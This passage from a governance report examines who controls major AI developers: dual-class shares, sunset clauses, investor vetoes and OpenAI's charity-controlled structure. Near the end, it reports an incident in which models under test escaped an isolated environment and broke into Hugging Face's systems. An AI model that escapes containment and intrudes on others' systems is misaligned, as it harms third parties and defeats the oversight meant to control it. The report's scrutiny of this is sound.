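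The increase hasn't been steady. Renaissance Capital, which uses a different sample, found that dual-class companies made up 32% of IPOs in the boom of 2021 and 14% in the slump a year later. Founders may find it easier to get these terms when investors are eager. If so, the terms at AI companies partly reflect investor demand for AI stock, and may be weak evidence of whether founder control is a good idea.

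Dual-class technology companies have done better than single-class ones after going public, relative to similar companies. Lichtenberg reports Ritter's comparison of stock returns over the three years after an IPO. Among technology companies that have gone public since 1980, dual-class companies beat similar companies by about 19 percentage points, while single-class companies trailed theirs by 2.4 points.

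This is decent evidence that extra votes don't quickly ruin a company, but much weaker evidence that they help. Investors accept dual-class shares most readily from companies they are already eager to own, and those companies might have done just as well with one class of shares. A few very large successes can also pull up an average.

Three years may also be too short to see the main drawback. A founder well suited to running a company at its IPO may no longer be a decade later. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones and followed their valuations as they aged. The dual-class companies started out with higher valuations on average, but the advantage disappeared around six to nine years after the IPO.

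A founder's incentives can also get worse over time as he sells shares. When a decision lowers Meta's value, Zuckerberg bears about 13.5% of the loss and other shareholders bear the rest. If he sold down to the 9.1% threshold, he would have the same control but bear less of the loss. With 100 votes per share, a founder could make every decision while bearing about 1% of the loss.

### Sunset clauses

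The usual remedy is a sunset clause that turns supervoting shares into ordinary ones. In a letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors asked for a single class of stock or, failing that, a sunset clause. The Council, an association of pension funds and other large investors, holds that extra votes should end within seven years of an IPO unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them.

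The seven-year limit fits the valuation study fairly well. Requiring each class of shareholders to agree to an extension is also sensible, because ordinary shareholders can keep a founder they are happy with, but the founder can't extend the arrangement alone.

Under that policy, Zuckerberg's extra votes would have expired in 2019, seven years after Facebook's IPO, unless ordinary shareholders had chosen to keep them. If every share carried one vote today, he would still be Meta's largest shareholder, with 13.5% of the votes, and the investment manager BlackRock would have about 6%. No shareholder would be close to controlling the company, so letting the extra votes expire would end Zuckerberg's control of Meta.

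A sunset clause on extra votes would reduce the founder's control less at SpaceX. Musk's extra votes would expire in 2033, but if he still held 46% of the shares, he would win any vote unless about 85% or more of the other shares opposed him. He would keep control in practice until he sold a lot of stock or the company issued a lot more. The clause would reduce his control more if it also ended his right to choose 51% of the directors and his protection from dismissal.

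The right length for a time-based sunset is also harder to judge for AI. The valuation study measures when founder control stops being good for shareholders. If the worry is that someone could misuse very powerful AI, the relevant date is when AI becomes that powerful, which could easily be before 2033. A sunset triggered by an event might work better in principle, but the charter would have to define the event, and people have been arguing about the definition of AGI for years.

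A sunset on the founder's extra votes also has to be in place before the company goes public. After that, shareholders can't add one without the founder's consent, as Meta's shareholders have found.

### The case for founder control

Defenders of extra votes usually argue that they protect a company from investors who care mostly about the next few quarters. Meta's board argues that its structure lets directors and managers "focus on the long term". Even the Council of Institutional Investors acknowledges that founder-led companies can create a lot of value.

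This argument is stronger for AI. Suppose a company has a new model that would earn billions but might help people build weapons. A founder with secure voting control could hold it back for a year despite shareholders' complaints, while a chief executive whose shareholders could replace the board might be removed before then. Concentrated control is safer if the founder is careful and the investors are not.

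But the same votes would protect a reckless founder from careful investors, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which kind of founder will hold them. xAI is a discouraging example. It was briefly a benefit corporation but dropped that formal commitment to the public, even though Musk had as much freedom from outside pressure as any founder in the industry.

The four questions give similar answers for all three companies:

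| | Meta | SpaceX, including xAI | Thinking Machines Lab, as reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can choose most directors? | Zuckerberg | Musk | The founding team, if it votes together |
| Who can replace the chief executive? | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Only Musk, in effect | Murati, unless shareholders remove her from the board |
| Who can sell or license the core assets? | The board and Zuckerberg | The board and Musk | Murati, with the founding team's votes for a full sale |
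| Who can change these rules? | The board and Zuckerberg | The board and Musk | Murati and the founding team |

Zuckerberg and Musk have each captured their company in the sense used here, because neither needs the consent of anyone independent of him. Murati comes close to this at Thinking Machines. She may depend on her co-founders' shares for some decisions, though it isn't clear how independent of her the remaining co-founders are.

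Protection from short-term investors would justify some of these powers. A founder needs a majority of the votes for directors to stop impatient shareholders from replacing the board, and a veto over mergers to block a takeover. The clause that stops SpaceX's directors from dismissing Musk is much harder to justify. He can choose all of those directors himself, so it protects him from people he picked, who might know something alarming that shareholders don't. Protection from short-term investors also doesn't justify passing the extra votes to Musk's family, or letting Murati outvote every other director on every subject.

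A company can resist impatient investors without giving one person all the votes. Any holder who doesn't need a quick profit could resist them equally well, and several holders could also restrain one another. Anthropic has tried a version of this with its Class F share, which seven co-founders hold through a jointly owned company.

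## What investors receive: board seats, vetoes and non-voting shares

Outside investors usually own too little of a young company to outvote its founders, so they negotiate other protections. They buy preferred stock, which has first claim on the proceeds if the company is sold, and ask for a board seat, regular financial reports and a veto over certain decisions. Investors in the main AI companies have departed from these terms in different ways. Google bought DeepMind outright, Microsoft funded OpenAI for years without a vote on its board, and Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic through shares that carry almost no votes.

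### The standard package

Many US startups begin with model documents from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). Morgan Lewis' *What’s New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024) lists five main ones: the charter, a stock purchase agreement, an investors' rights agreement, an agreement on reselling shares, and a voting agreement. The voting agreement typically commits shareholders to elect the investors' nominee to the board. The investors' rights agreement covers access to accounts and budgets, and often the right to buy shares in later rounds.

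Under one version of the NVCA's model charter, when a company is sold, preferred shareholders receive the greater of their original price and what they would get as common shareholders. Suppose an investor paid $20 million for 20% of a company. If a buyer offers $60 million, the investor takes $20 million, because 20% of the price would be only $12 million. If the offer is $25 million, the investor still gets $20 million and the other shareholders split $5 million. The investor might want to accept such an offer while the founders want to hold out, which is one reason investors ask for a say over a sale.

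The model charter treats an exclusive license of substantially all the assets like a sale. It also suggests naming important assets, such as intellectual property, so an AI company could name its model weights. A non-exclusive license would not count as a sale under the charter, even if it gave a competitor a working copy of the company's best model.

Lawyers call investors' vetoes protective provisions. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2016), they usually apply while a minimum number of preferred shares is outstanding, and a majority of those shares, or sometimes more, must approve each listed action. Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet* says some lead investors ask for an approval threshold that can't be met without their vote, which gives them a veto even if they hold less than half of the preferred stock.

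### How vetoes can add up to control

Suppose Larkspur AI never created its trust and raised money in the usual way. The founder has 55 of its 100 shares, employees have 20, and investors have 25 preferred shares. Every share has one vote. A fund called Northgate holds 15 of the preferred shares and chooses one of the five directors, and the founder chooses the other four. A majority of the preferred stock must approve these actions, most of which appear in the typical list in Rutan (2026), in *Protective Provisions*:

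| Vetoed action | What the founder can't do without consent |
|---|---|
| Issue stock that ranks above the existing preferred | Offer a new investor better protection |
| Issue any other new preferred stock | Raise money on the existing terms |
| Take on large debts | Borrow to pay for computing |
| Sell or dissolve the company | Accept an offer from a larger competitor |
| Change the charter or bylaws | Remove these vetoes |
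| Enlarge the pool of staff stock options | Recruit many researchers with shares |

Northgate has 15% of the votes in Larkspur but 60% of the preferred stock, so it can block everything on this list by itself.

Suppose Northgate wants a new chief executive. Nothing on the list lets it dismiss the current one. But Larkspur has $120 million in the bank and spends $20 million a month more than it earns, so it will run out of money in six months. To raise more, it would normally sell preferred stock, borrow, or find a buyer, and Northgate can block all of these until the founder agrees to replace the chief executive.

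The threat has limits. Northgate would lose money too if Larkspur collapsed, so the founder might bet that it won't follow through. Larkspur could also cut its spending or license its model non-exclusively, and a profitable company could ignore most of the list for years. AI developers are unusually exposed because they keep needing more money for computing.

Northgate hasn't captured Larkspur in the sense used here, since it can't choose most of the directors or sell the company without the founder's agreement. Its vetoes limit what the founder can do, but they don't reliably protect the public, because Northgate can waive them in return for better financial terms.

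Some investors get more direct powers. The NVCA's model investors' rights agreement has an optional list of decisions that need approval from a director the investors chose, including hiring or dismissing senior executives and licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business. If Northgate's agreement included that list, its single director could block the founder on the second and third questions about capture.

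Business Law Today advises that preferred shareholders' special rights must be stated clearly, because courts will not presume them. In 2002, the venture firm Benchmark had vetoes protecting its stock in Juniper Financial, which planned to merge with its own subsidiary and put a new class of stock ahead of Benchmark's. A Delaware court refused to stop the merger because the vetoes didn't clearly cover mergers.

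### DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders asked for promises as part of the deal, including an ethics board and a ban on using the lab's technology for military or surveillance purposes.

The ethics promise seems to have been stronger than most corporate pledges. In 2019, *The Economist*'s sister magazine *1843* reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the acquisition. The agreement would have put any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built under the legal control of the ethics board.

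Google never published the board's membership. Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) describes one meeting, at SpaceX's headquarters in 2015. Elon Musk attended, and a few months later he helped found OpenAI, a competitor.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had considered a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought a single company shouldn't control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, runs the combined lab.

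The military promise also weakened. Google later pledged in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025 in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote.

DeepMind had little power to hold Google to the original terms. Google owned all of the shares, so no independent shareholder could veto a change. The people with the best claim to enforce the agreement worked for Google and needed its money, because the lab was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year. They could have threatened to leave, but leaving would have meant giving up the computing power and most of the staff. If the founders had kept a class of shares with a veto over changes to the ethics agreement, Google would at least have needed their consent.

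Google's parent company, Alphabet, ultimately controls Google DeepMind. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025 through shares with ten votes each. They can decide who sits on Alphabet's board if they agree.

### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI

In July 2019, Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in a for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI's nonprofit controlled. It committed billions more over the next four years but had no vote on the nonprofit's board, which chose its own members.

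OpenAI capped the return for the subsidiary's first round of investors at 100 times their money and planned lower multiples for later rounds. An investor who put in $10 million under the first cap could receive at most $1 billion, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit.

Microsoft got much of the value of its OpenAI investment from contracts. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and in 2020 it obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. Its broader rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft could not choose the board's directors, but their decision about AGI could limit the technology it received.

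When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had no formal power to stop it. Microsoft afterwards received a board observer seat, which let its representative attend meetings and see confidential papers but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

Microsoft's contracts gave it a strong position when OpenAI planned to restructure by replacing capped returns with ordinary shares. OpenAI couldn't rewrite Microsoft's financial rights and license without Microsoft's agreement, so the contracts had an effect similar to that of a protective provision.

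OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on new terms in October 2025. Microsoft received about 27% of the restructured company, a stake then worth around $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI. An independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, so the company's board could no longer decide this alone. OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

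OpenAI's charity appoints the directors of the restructured company, so Microsoft still can't choose a majority of them or replace the chief executive. Microsoft's license matters more for the third question. It lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models for years without buying the company, and a new board would have to honor it even if the directors disliked it.

### Anthropic's investors

Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested early. According to Kantrowitz's *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Schmidt said that investors had "essentially no data" at that stage, so they had to decide based on the people.

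Investors later gained a seat on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes a seven-seat board in October 2026, shortly before the company's IPO. Holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. Common shareholders elected two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Anthropic's trust could fill the other four seats.

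One of the trust's seats was vacant, which made Razavi's vote more important. If the trust's three directors opposed the two Amodeis, Razavi could give the directors a 4–2 majority. If she sided with the Amodeis, the vote would be tied 3–3, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break the tie.

An earlier charter gave the investors' director more power. Some decisions needed approval from either that director or at least 61% of the board. If the trust had filled three of five board seats, its directors would have made up 60% of the board, just below the threshold, so they would have needed another director's support for those decisions. A confidential investors' rights agreement listed the decisions, so the public couldn't tell whether they included dismissing the chief executive.

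loops found that this approval rule had disappeared from the charter by October 2026, although some new share issues still triggered anti-dilution protections if the investors' director didn't approve them. Later that month Anthropic published an investors' rights agreement among the 33 exhibits to its IPO filing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

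Anthropic's investors lost their separate board seat with the IPO. Three directors are now elected in a general shareholder vote, in which the founders' company has 50.1%, and the trust elects the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

#### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google could not vote for the investors' director on Anthropic's board because they held non-voting preferred stock. Court documents reported by *The New York Times* in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no board seat or observer. Non-voting preferred stock also didn't count in the shareholder votes that could override Anthropic's trust, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

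After the IPO, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, all of it in non-voting Class N stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon also has convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but the notes can convert only while Amazon owns 12% or less. Amazon could have waived that limit for the IPO but chose not to.

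If every share in Anthropic carried one vote, the two companies would together hold 28% of the votes, or about 35% if Amazon's notes converted in full. The two companies compete and might rarely vote together, but a combined stake of that size could still decide many contested votes if Class N did not prevent it.

Amazon and Google together probably hold most of Class N, so they could use its separate class vote to block a charter amendment aimed at their stock, but not to choose a director or stop an ordinary license.

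A non-voting Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Someone who bought Amazon's whole stake would therefore get votes that Amazon never had. But even buying all of Amazon's and Google's shares wouldn't give anyone control, because the founders' company can outvote all the Class A shares combined.

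Anthropic's biggest investors also have power over it that doesn't come from their shares. Google tied $30 billion of its promised funding to revenue targets, Rijo reports, and both companies supply Anthropic with computing.

### FTX's stake as a test

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, reportedly supplied $500 million of the $580 million Anthropic raised in its second funding round. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, its Anthropic shares became an asset to sell to repay its customers and other creditors. If those shares had carried important control rights, the bankruptcy could have transferred those rights to the highest bidder.

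Dario Amodei told Kantrowitz that Bankman-Fried seemed interested in safety, but that Anthropic saw enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024), which reproduces a CNBC report from that year, confirms that FTX held Class B shares without voting rights.

FTX reportedly owned 13.56% of Anthropic at first and about 8% by the time of the sale. Dilution can explain the drop, since the stake would have fallen that far once new shares made up 41% of the enlarged company. FTX was never close to a majority, but it had provided about 86% of the money in its round. If shares from that round had carried their own board seat or veto, FTX would probably have controlled that right alone, and its bankruptcy managers could have sold it.

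In March 2024 the managers agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake for $884 million. Unchained reports that the largest buyer, at close to $500 million, was a company linked to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the United Arab Emirates. The trading firm Jane Street was the second-largest buyer. The managers sold the remainder later that year.

There is no sign that the buyers gained any control of Anthropic. The shares carried no ordinary voting rights, and FTX had no board seat to transfer. The Amodeis also had the right to challenge buyers, according to Newsio. Anthropic ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds, but it didn't object to Mubadala.

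This is good evidence that non-voting stock can survive an investor's bankruptcy without shifting control. The founders' right to challenge buyers is a separate protection and also gives them power over who can invest. Anthropic (2026) later warned that its bylaws voided any share transfer the board had not approved. Neither restriction would suit shares that trade publicly every day, so after the IPO Anthropic relies much more on limiting the votes a buyer can get.

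### The four questions

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all put billions into an AI developer, but only Google's purchase of DeepMind gave the investor control of the company:

| | DeepMind after the 2014 sale | OpenAI after October 2025 | Anthropic after the IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can choose most directors? | Google | OpenAI's charity | Anthropic's trust |
| Who can replace the chief executive? | Google | The board | The board |
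| Who can sell or license the core assets? | Google, subject at first to its promises | The board, with further approval for a full sale; Microsoft already has a license | The board, with the founders' votes for a full sale |
| Who can change these rules? | Google | Mainly the board and the charity; Microsoft must agree to changes in its contracts | The board and the founders, plus any class whose rights would suffer |

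Google took control of DeepMind by buying it. Microsoft has not taken control of OpenAI, nor have Amazon and Google taken control of Anthropic, but someone else may still control a company when its investors don't. Anthropic's founders, for example, gain power whenever its investors give up voting rights.

### What competition authorities concluded

Competition authorities have examined whether these partnerships counted as mergers, which is a different question from who controls the company. Under UK law, a merger can occur when one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, which takes much less than a majority of the votes.

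The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it, so there was no new merger to review. The European Commission had already concluded in 2024 that Microsoft hadn't acquired lasting control. Germany's competition authority also thought Microsoft had gained significant influence in 2019, but found that OpenAI did too little business in Germany at the time for merger rules to apply.

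In 2024, the CMA found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It cleared Amazon's partnership with Anthropic the same year because Anthropic's UK sales, and the two companies' combined share of the relevant markets, were too small for a review, so it didn't have to decide how much influence Amazon had. Anthropic is much larger now, and that reasoning might no longer work.

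The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied all three partnerships without deciding whether any broke the law. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the investors had received various combinations of consultation rights, control rights, exclusivity and confidential information. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry, said in November 2026 that the investors' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its partners are also its competitors and may gain insight into its operations.

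The CMA has treated one AI deal as a merger even though the buyer didn't acquire the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a startup led by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and licensed its models non-exclusively for a reported total of $650 million. Inflection kept its shares, board and models, but lost most of the people who knew how to build its next model. The CMA approved the deal that September after finding that it had jurisdiction.

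## A charity that controls the company: OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and the same charity still controls it, although it held only about a quarter of the business after the 2025 restructuring. The charity is now named the OpenAI Foundation, and its directors choose their own successors. OpenAI has restructured the business twice, in 2019 and 2025, mainly to raise money.

### 2015: no shareholders

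OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware on December 8, 2015 as a non-stock corporation, according to papers OpenAI (2017) filed with California's charity regulator. A non-stock corporation has no shares, so nobody can gain control by buying them. OpenAI's directors were its only members, and only members could elect or remove a director, as the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026).

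This structure protects well against an outside buyer but not against a majority of the directors, who can remove the others and choose their replacements. The main outside check is the state attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

### 2019: capped profits

After the 2017 talks collapsed, OpenAI still needed far more money than donors would give. In 2019 it moved its staff and research into a for-profit partnership, which later became a limited liability company. The charity's directors ran this business directly, without a second board. OpenAI warned investors in writing that it would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation", and that the mission came before profit.

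How much the 100-fold cap on first-round returns mattered depended on how valuable OpenAI became. Suppose someone paid $10 million for 1% of the partnership, which valued the whole at $1 billion, and later rounds never diluted that 1%:

| Total paid out to all owners | Investor's share without a cap | Investor's share with the cap | Excess that goes to the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
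| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The cap would take effect only if the total payout exceeded 100 times the valuation at which the investor bought. For that to happen, OpenAI would have to become one of the most valuable companies in history, which its founders thought AGI might make possible.

Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. Directors could still work for the business they oversaw, as three of the six (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) did in November 2023.

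The charity reportedly owned about 2% of the equity by then, but its board had all the control rights. It used them that month to dismiss Altman, who returned within days.

### The plan to end the charity's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation. The charity would keep a "significant" stake but lose control, and it would hire staff to fund work in health care, education and science. Fried and Reiter trace the plan at least partly to the Japanese investor SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing the profit cap.

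Former employees and legal advocates organized the opposition under the name Not For Private Gain. They argued in *An Open Letter*, sent to the two attorneys general in April 2025, that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. They said a large grant budget could not replace the power to decide how OpenAI developed AGI, so giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the public.

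The price was also in dispute. Press reports in January 2025 put the charity's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's most recent valuation and 9% of the valuation it was then seeking.

On February 10, 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI abandoned the conversion. The board unanimously rejected the offer on February 14, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale.

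Musk could not bypass the directors and take his offer to shareholders, because the charity had none. But his bid made the $30 billion figure harder to defend, because the directors would have had to explain why the charity should give up control for less than a third of what he had offered. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since Musk was bidding for control and the $30 billion was the value of a stake without it.

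The bid also gave OpenAI's leaders a reason of their own to keep the charity in charge. Within a week, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering giving the charity special voting rights that could block a hostile takeover. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain point out in their *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that such rights would strengthen the existing directors against large shareholders even if those directors cared mainly about the company.

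### The reversal

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more power over the plan than Musk did, because OpenAI needed them not to object. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to "serious deliberation", consultation with civic leaders and discussions with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general. Musk's bid may have contributed, but the attorneys general better explain the decision, since they could have gone to court to stop the transaction.

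Not For Private Gain replied that keeping control wouldn't be enough if the new company's directors could weigh the mission against profit. The final terms met this objection only for safety and security decisions. Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI on October 27, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day.

In his lawsuit, Musk later asked the court to unwind the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, Bloomberg reported. The verdict in May 2026 left the structure in place.

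### The Foundation's economic stake

The business is now a Delaware public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of it, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, which gives it the right to receive an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

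In exchange, the Foundation gave up its claim on profits above the caps. Whether that was a good trade depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let *C* be the most that investors and employees could have received under the old caps, and *V* the total that OpenAI eventually pays out. Ignoring the warrant, future dilution and the Foundation's small earlier stake, the Foundation would have received *V* − *C* under the old terms once the caps were full, and would receive 0.26 × *V* under the new ones. The two amounts are equal when *V* is about 1.35 times *C*.

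If *C* were $1 trillion, a total payout of $1 trillion would give the Foundation $260 billion under the new terms and almost nothing under the old ones. A payout of $3 trillion would give it $780 billion under the new terms instead of $2 trillion. The new terms are therefore better for the Foundation if OpenAI is very successful, but much worse if its success is extreme, which is the case the caps were for. The actual caps are not public, so outsiders can't calculate how large the payout would have to be for the old terms to give the Foundation more.

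Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth when it may need to slow the company down. The 26% stake has a similar effect, though without a stake the Foundation would have less money to pursue its mission.

### Class N stock

The Foundation controls OpenAI through Class N common stock, which is separate from its 26% stake and unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N. The Foundation could sell the entire 26% and still choose OpenAI's directors, as Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Selling new shares to investors dilutes the 26% but not the Class N rights.

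The company's charter gives Class N a majority of the votes in director elections for as long as the Foundation owns one share of it. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) describes the result as the "sole power" to appoint directors, together with a power to remove them. It also lists six actions that the company can't take without the Foundation's written approval:

- amending its corporate governance guidelines
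- changing the public benefit stated in its charter
- agreeing to a merger or similar deal that counts as a "deemed liquidation event", or to any sale of material assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating or issuing other stock that can vote for directors, with an exception for one class, Class B
- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms Class N

The approval right over asset sales is broader than Delaware's "substantially all" rule. It might cover a sale of the weights of one important model, but probably not an ordinary license.

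#### What shareholders can do

Other shareholders can remove directors with two-thirds of the votes, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Published accounts differ on whether the Foundation's shares count in that vote. Fried and Reiter exclude them, while Not For Private Gain includes them.

If every share has one vote and the stakes are those of October 2025, employees and other investors, with 47% of the shares, can't force a removal without Microsoft's votes. If the Foundation's 26% doesn't count, a removal needs two-thirds of the other 74%, or 49.3% of all shares. If it does count and the Foundation opposes the removal, about 90% of the other shares must support it.

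Fried and Reiter think the shareholders' power to remove directors has "little bite", because the Foundation can immediately appoint a replacement. That seems mostly right, but shareholders could use it to remove the director who objects most often to risky releases. The Foundation would then have to find someone equally willing to object.

#### How the rights could end

Shareholders cannot abolish Class N stock without the Foundation's approval. The Foundation's board can give the stock up, however, and the California agreement leaves that decision to the board. The Foundation must notify the attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. In that time the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court, but he cannot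 veto the change himself.

Fried and Reiter see the lack of an investor override as a risk to the mission as well as to investors. Directors who answer to nobody may take drastic action that backfires, as they argue happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and several safety-minded staff later left. They found only one other company with a comparable arrangement and no override, Ben & Jerry's, and that arrangement also ended badly. Two cases are limited evidence, and an override would have its own drawback, because investors would be most tempted to use it when the directors were holding back a profitable model.

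### Power over safety decisions

On most matters, the company's directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the mission. On safety and security, they must "solely consider the Mission" under the charter, which protects them from liability for doing so. Jennings and Bonta required this.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter is not a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

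Altman or someone he designates makes the first decision on a release, Stokel-Walker explains. An internal staff group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the committee can then step in. The committee can therefore check the chief executive, but only if it notices a problem and acts on it.

The extent of the committee's power is unclear because two documents are private: the contract that gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and the September 2024 board resolution that sets out its authority. Neither the charter nor the California agreement fully defines "safety and security". A decision to release a model that can design viruses would surely count, but a contract with the Pentagon or a campaign against an AI law might not.

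#### Evidence that the committee uses it

When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony in *Musk v. Altman* is some evidence against this. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its questions had held up other releases, and that the company had not pushed back. He didn't say which models were delayed or for how long, so the requests could have been anything from routine to very disruptive.

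OpenAI disclosed an incident in July 2026 in which models it was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it was not required. The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it isn't known whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

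The committee consists of part-time directors, and as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Under the California agreement, the company must supply the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree, so that board is at least partly responsible if the committee lacks staff.

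### The same people on both boards

The structure's biggest weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Foundation directors are supposed to judge the company's directors and replace them if necessary, which means they are mostly overseeing themselves.

| | October 2025 | After the 2026 appointments, if nobody has left |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation directors | 8 | 11 |
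| Foundation directors who also vote on the company's board | 7 | 9 |
| Foundation directors who don't | 1 (Kolter) | 2 (Kolter and Paul Christiano) |

OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards avoids "fragmented governance". The overlap does have some advantages, since directors who attend the company's meetings know more about what it is doing, and two separate boards could deadlock and leave management unchecked. The 2019 structure had even less separation, since one board did both jobs.

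But that board's duty was to the charity's mission, and the shared directors now also have a duty to a company whose shareholders want a return. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The shared directors must take annual training on keeping the two roles separate. The company's own chief compliance officer helps deliver it, which is an odd choice for training meant to stop directors from favoring the company.

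A conflict of duties matters most when the company wants to do something that is profitable, bad for the mission and not clearly a safety matter. The company's directors may then weigh profit against the mission. When the same people meet as the Foundation's board, they should consider only the mission and, if necessary, replace the company directors who got the balance wrong, though few people would conclude that they ought to replace themselves.

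The independence rules don't solve this. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the agreement excludes only employees and managers and otherwise lets the company's board decide who qualifies. David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced. Both run banks that are prominent OpenAI customers, which gives them another reason to see the company's side. The conflict is fairly mild, since OpenAI probably needs their business more than they need its models.

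#### Directors who serve only the Foundation

The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have a second director, in addition to Kolter, who does not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation states that he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

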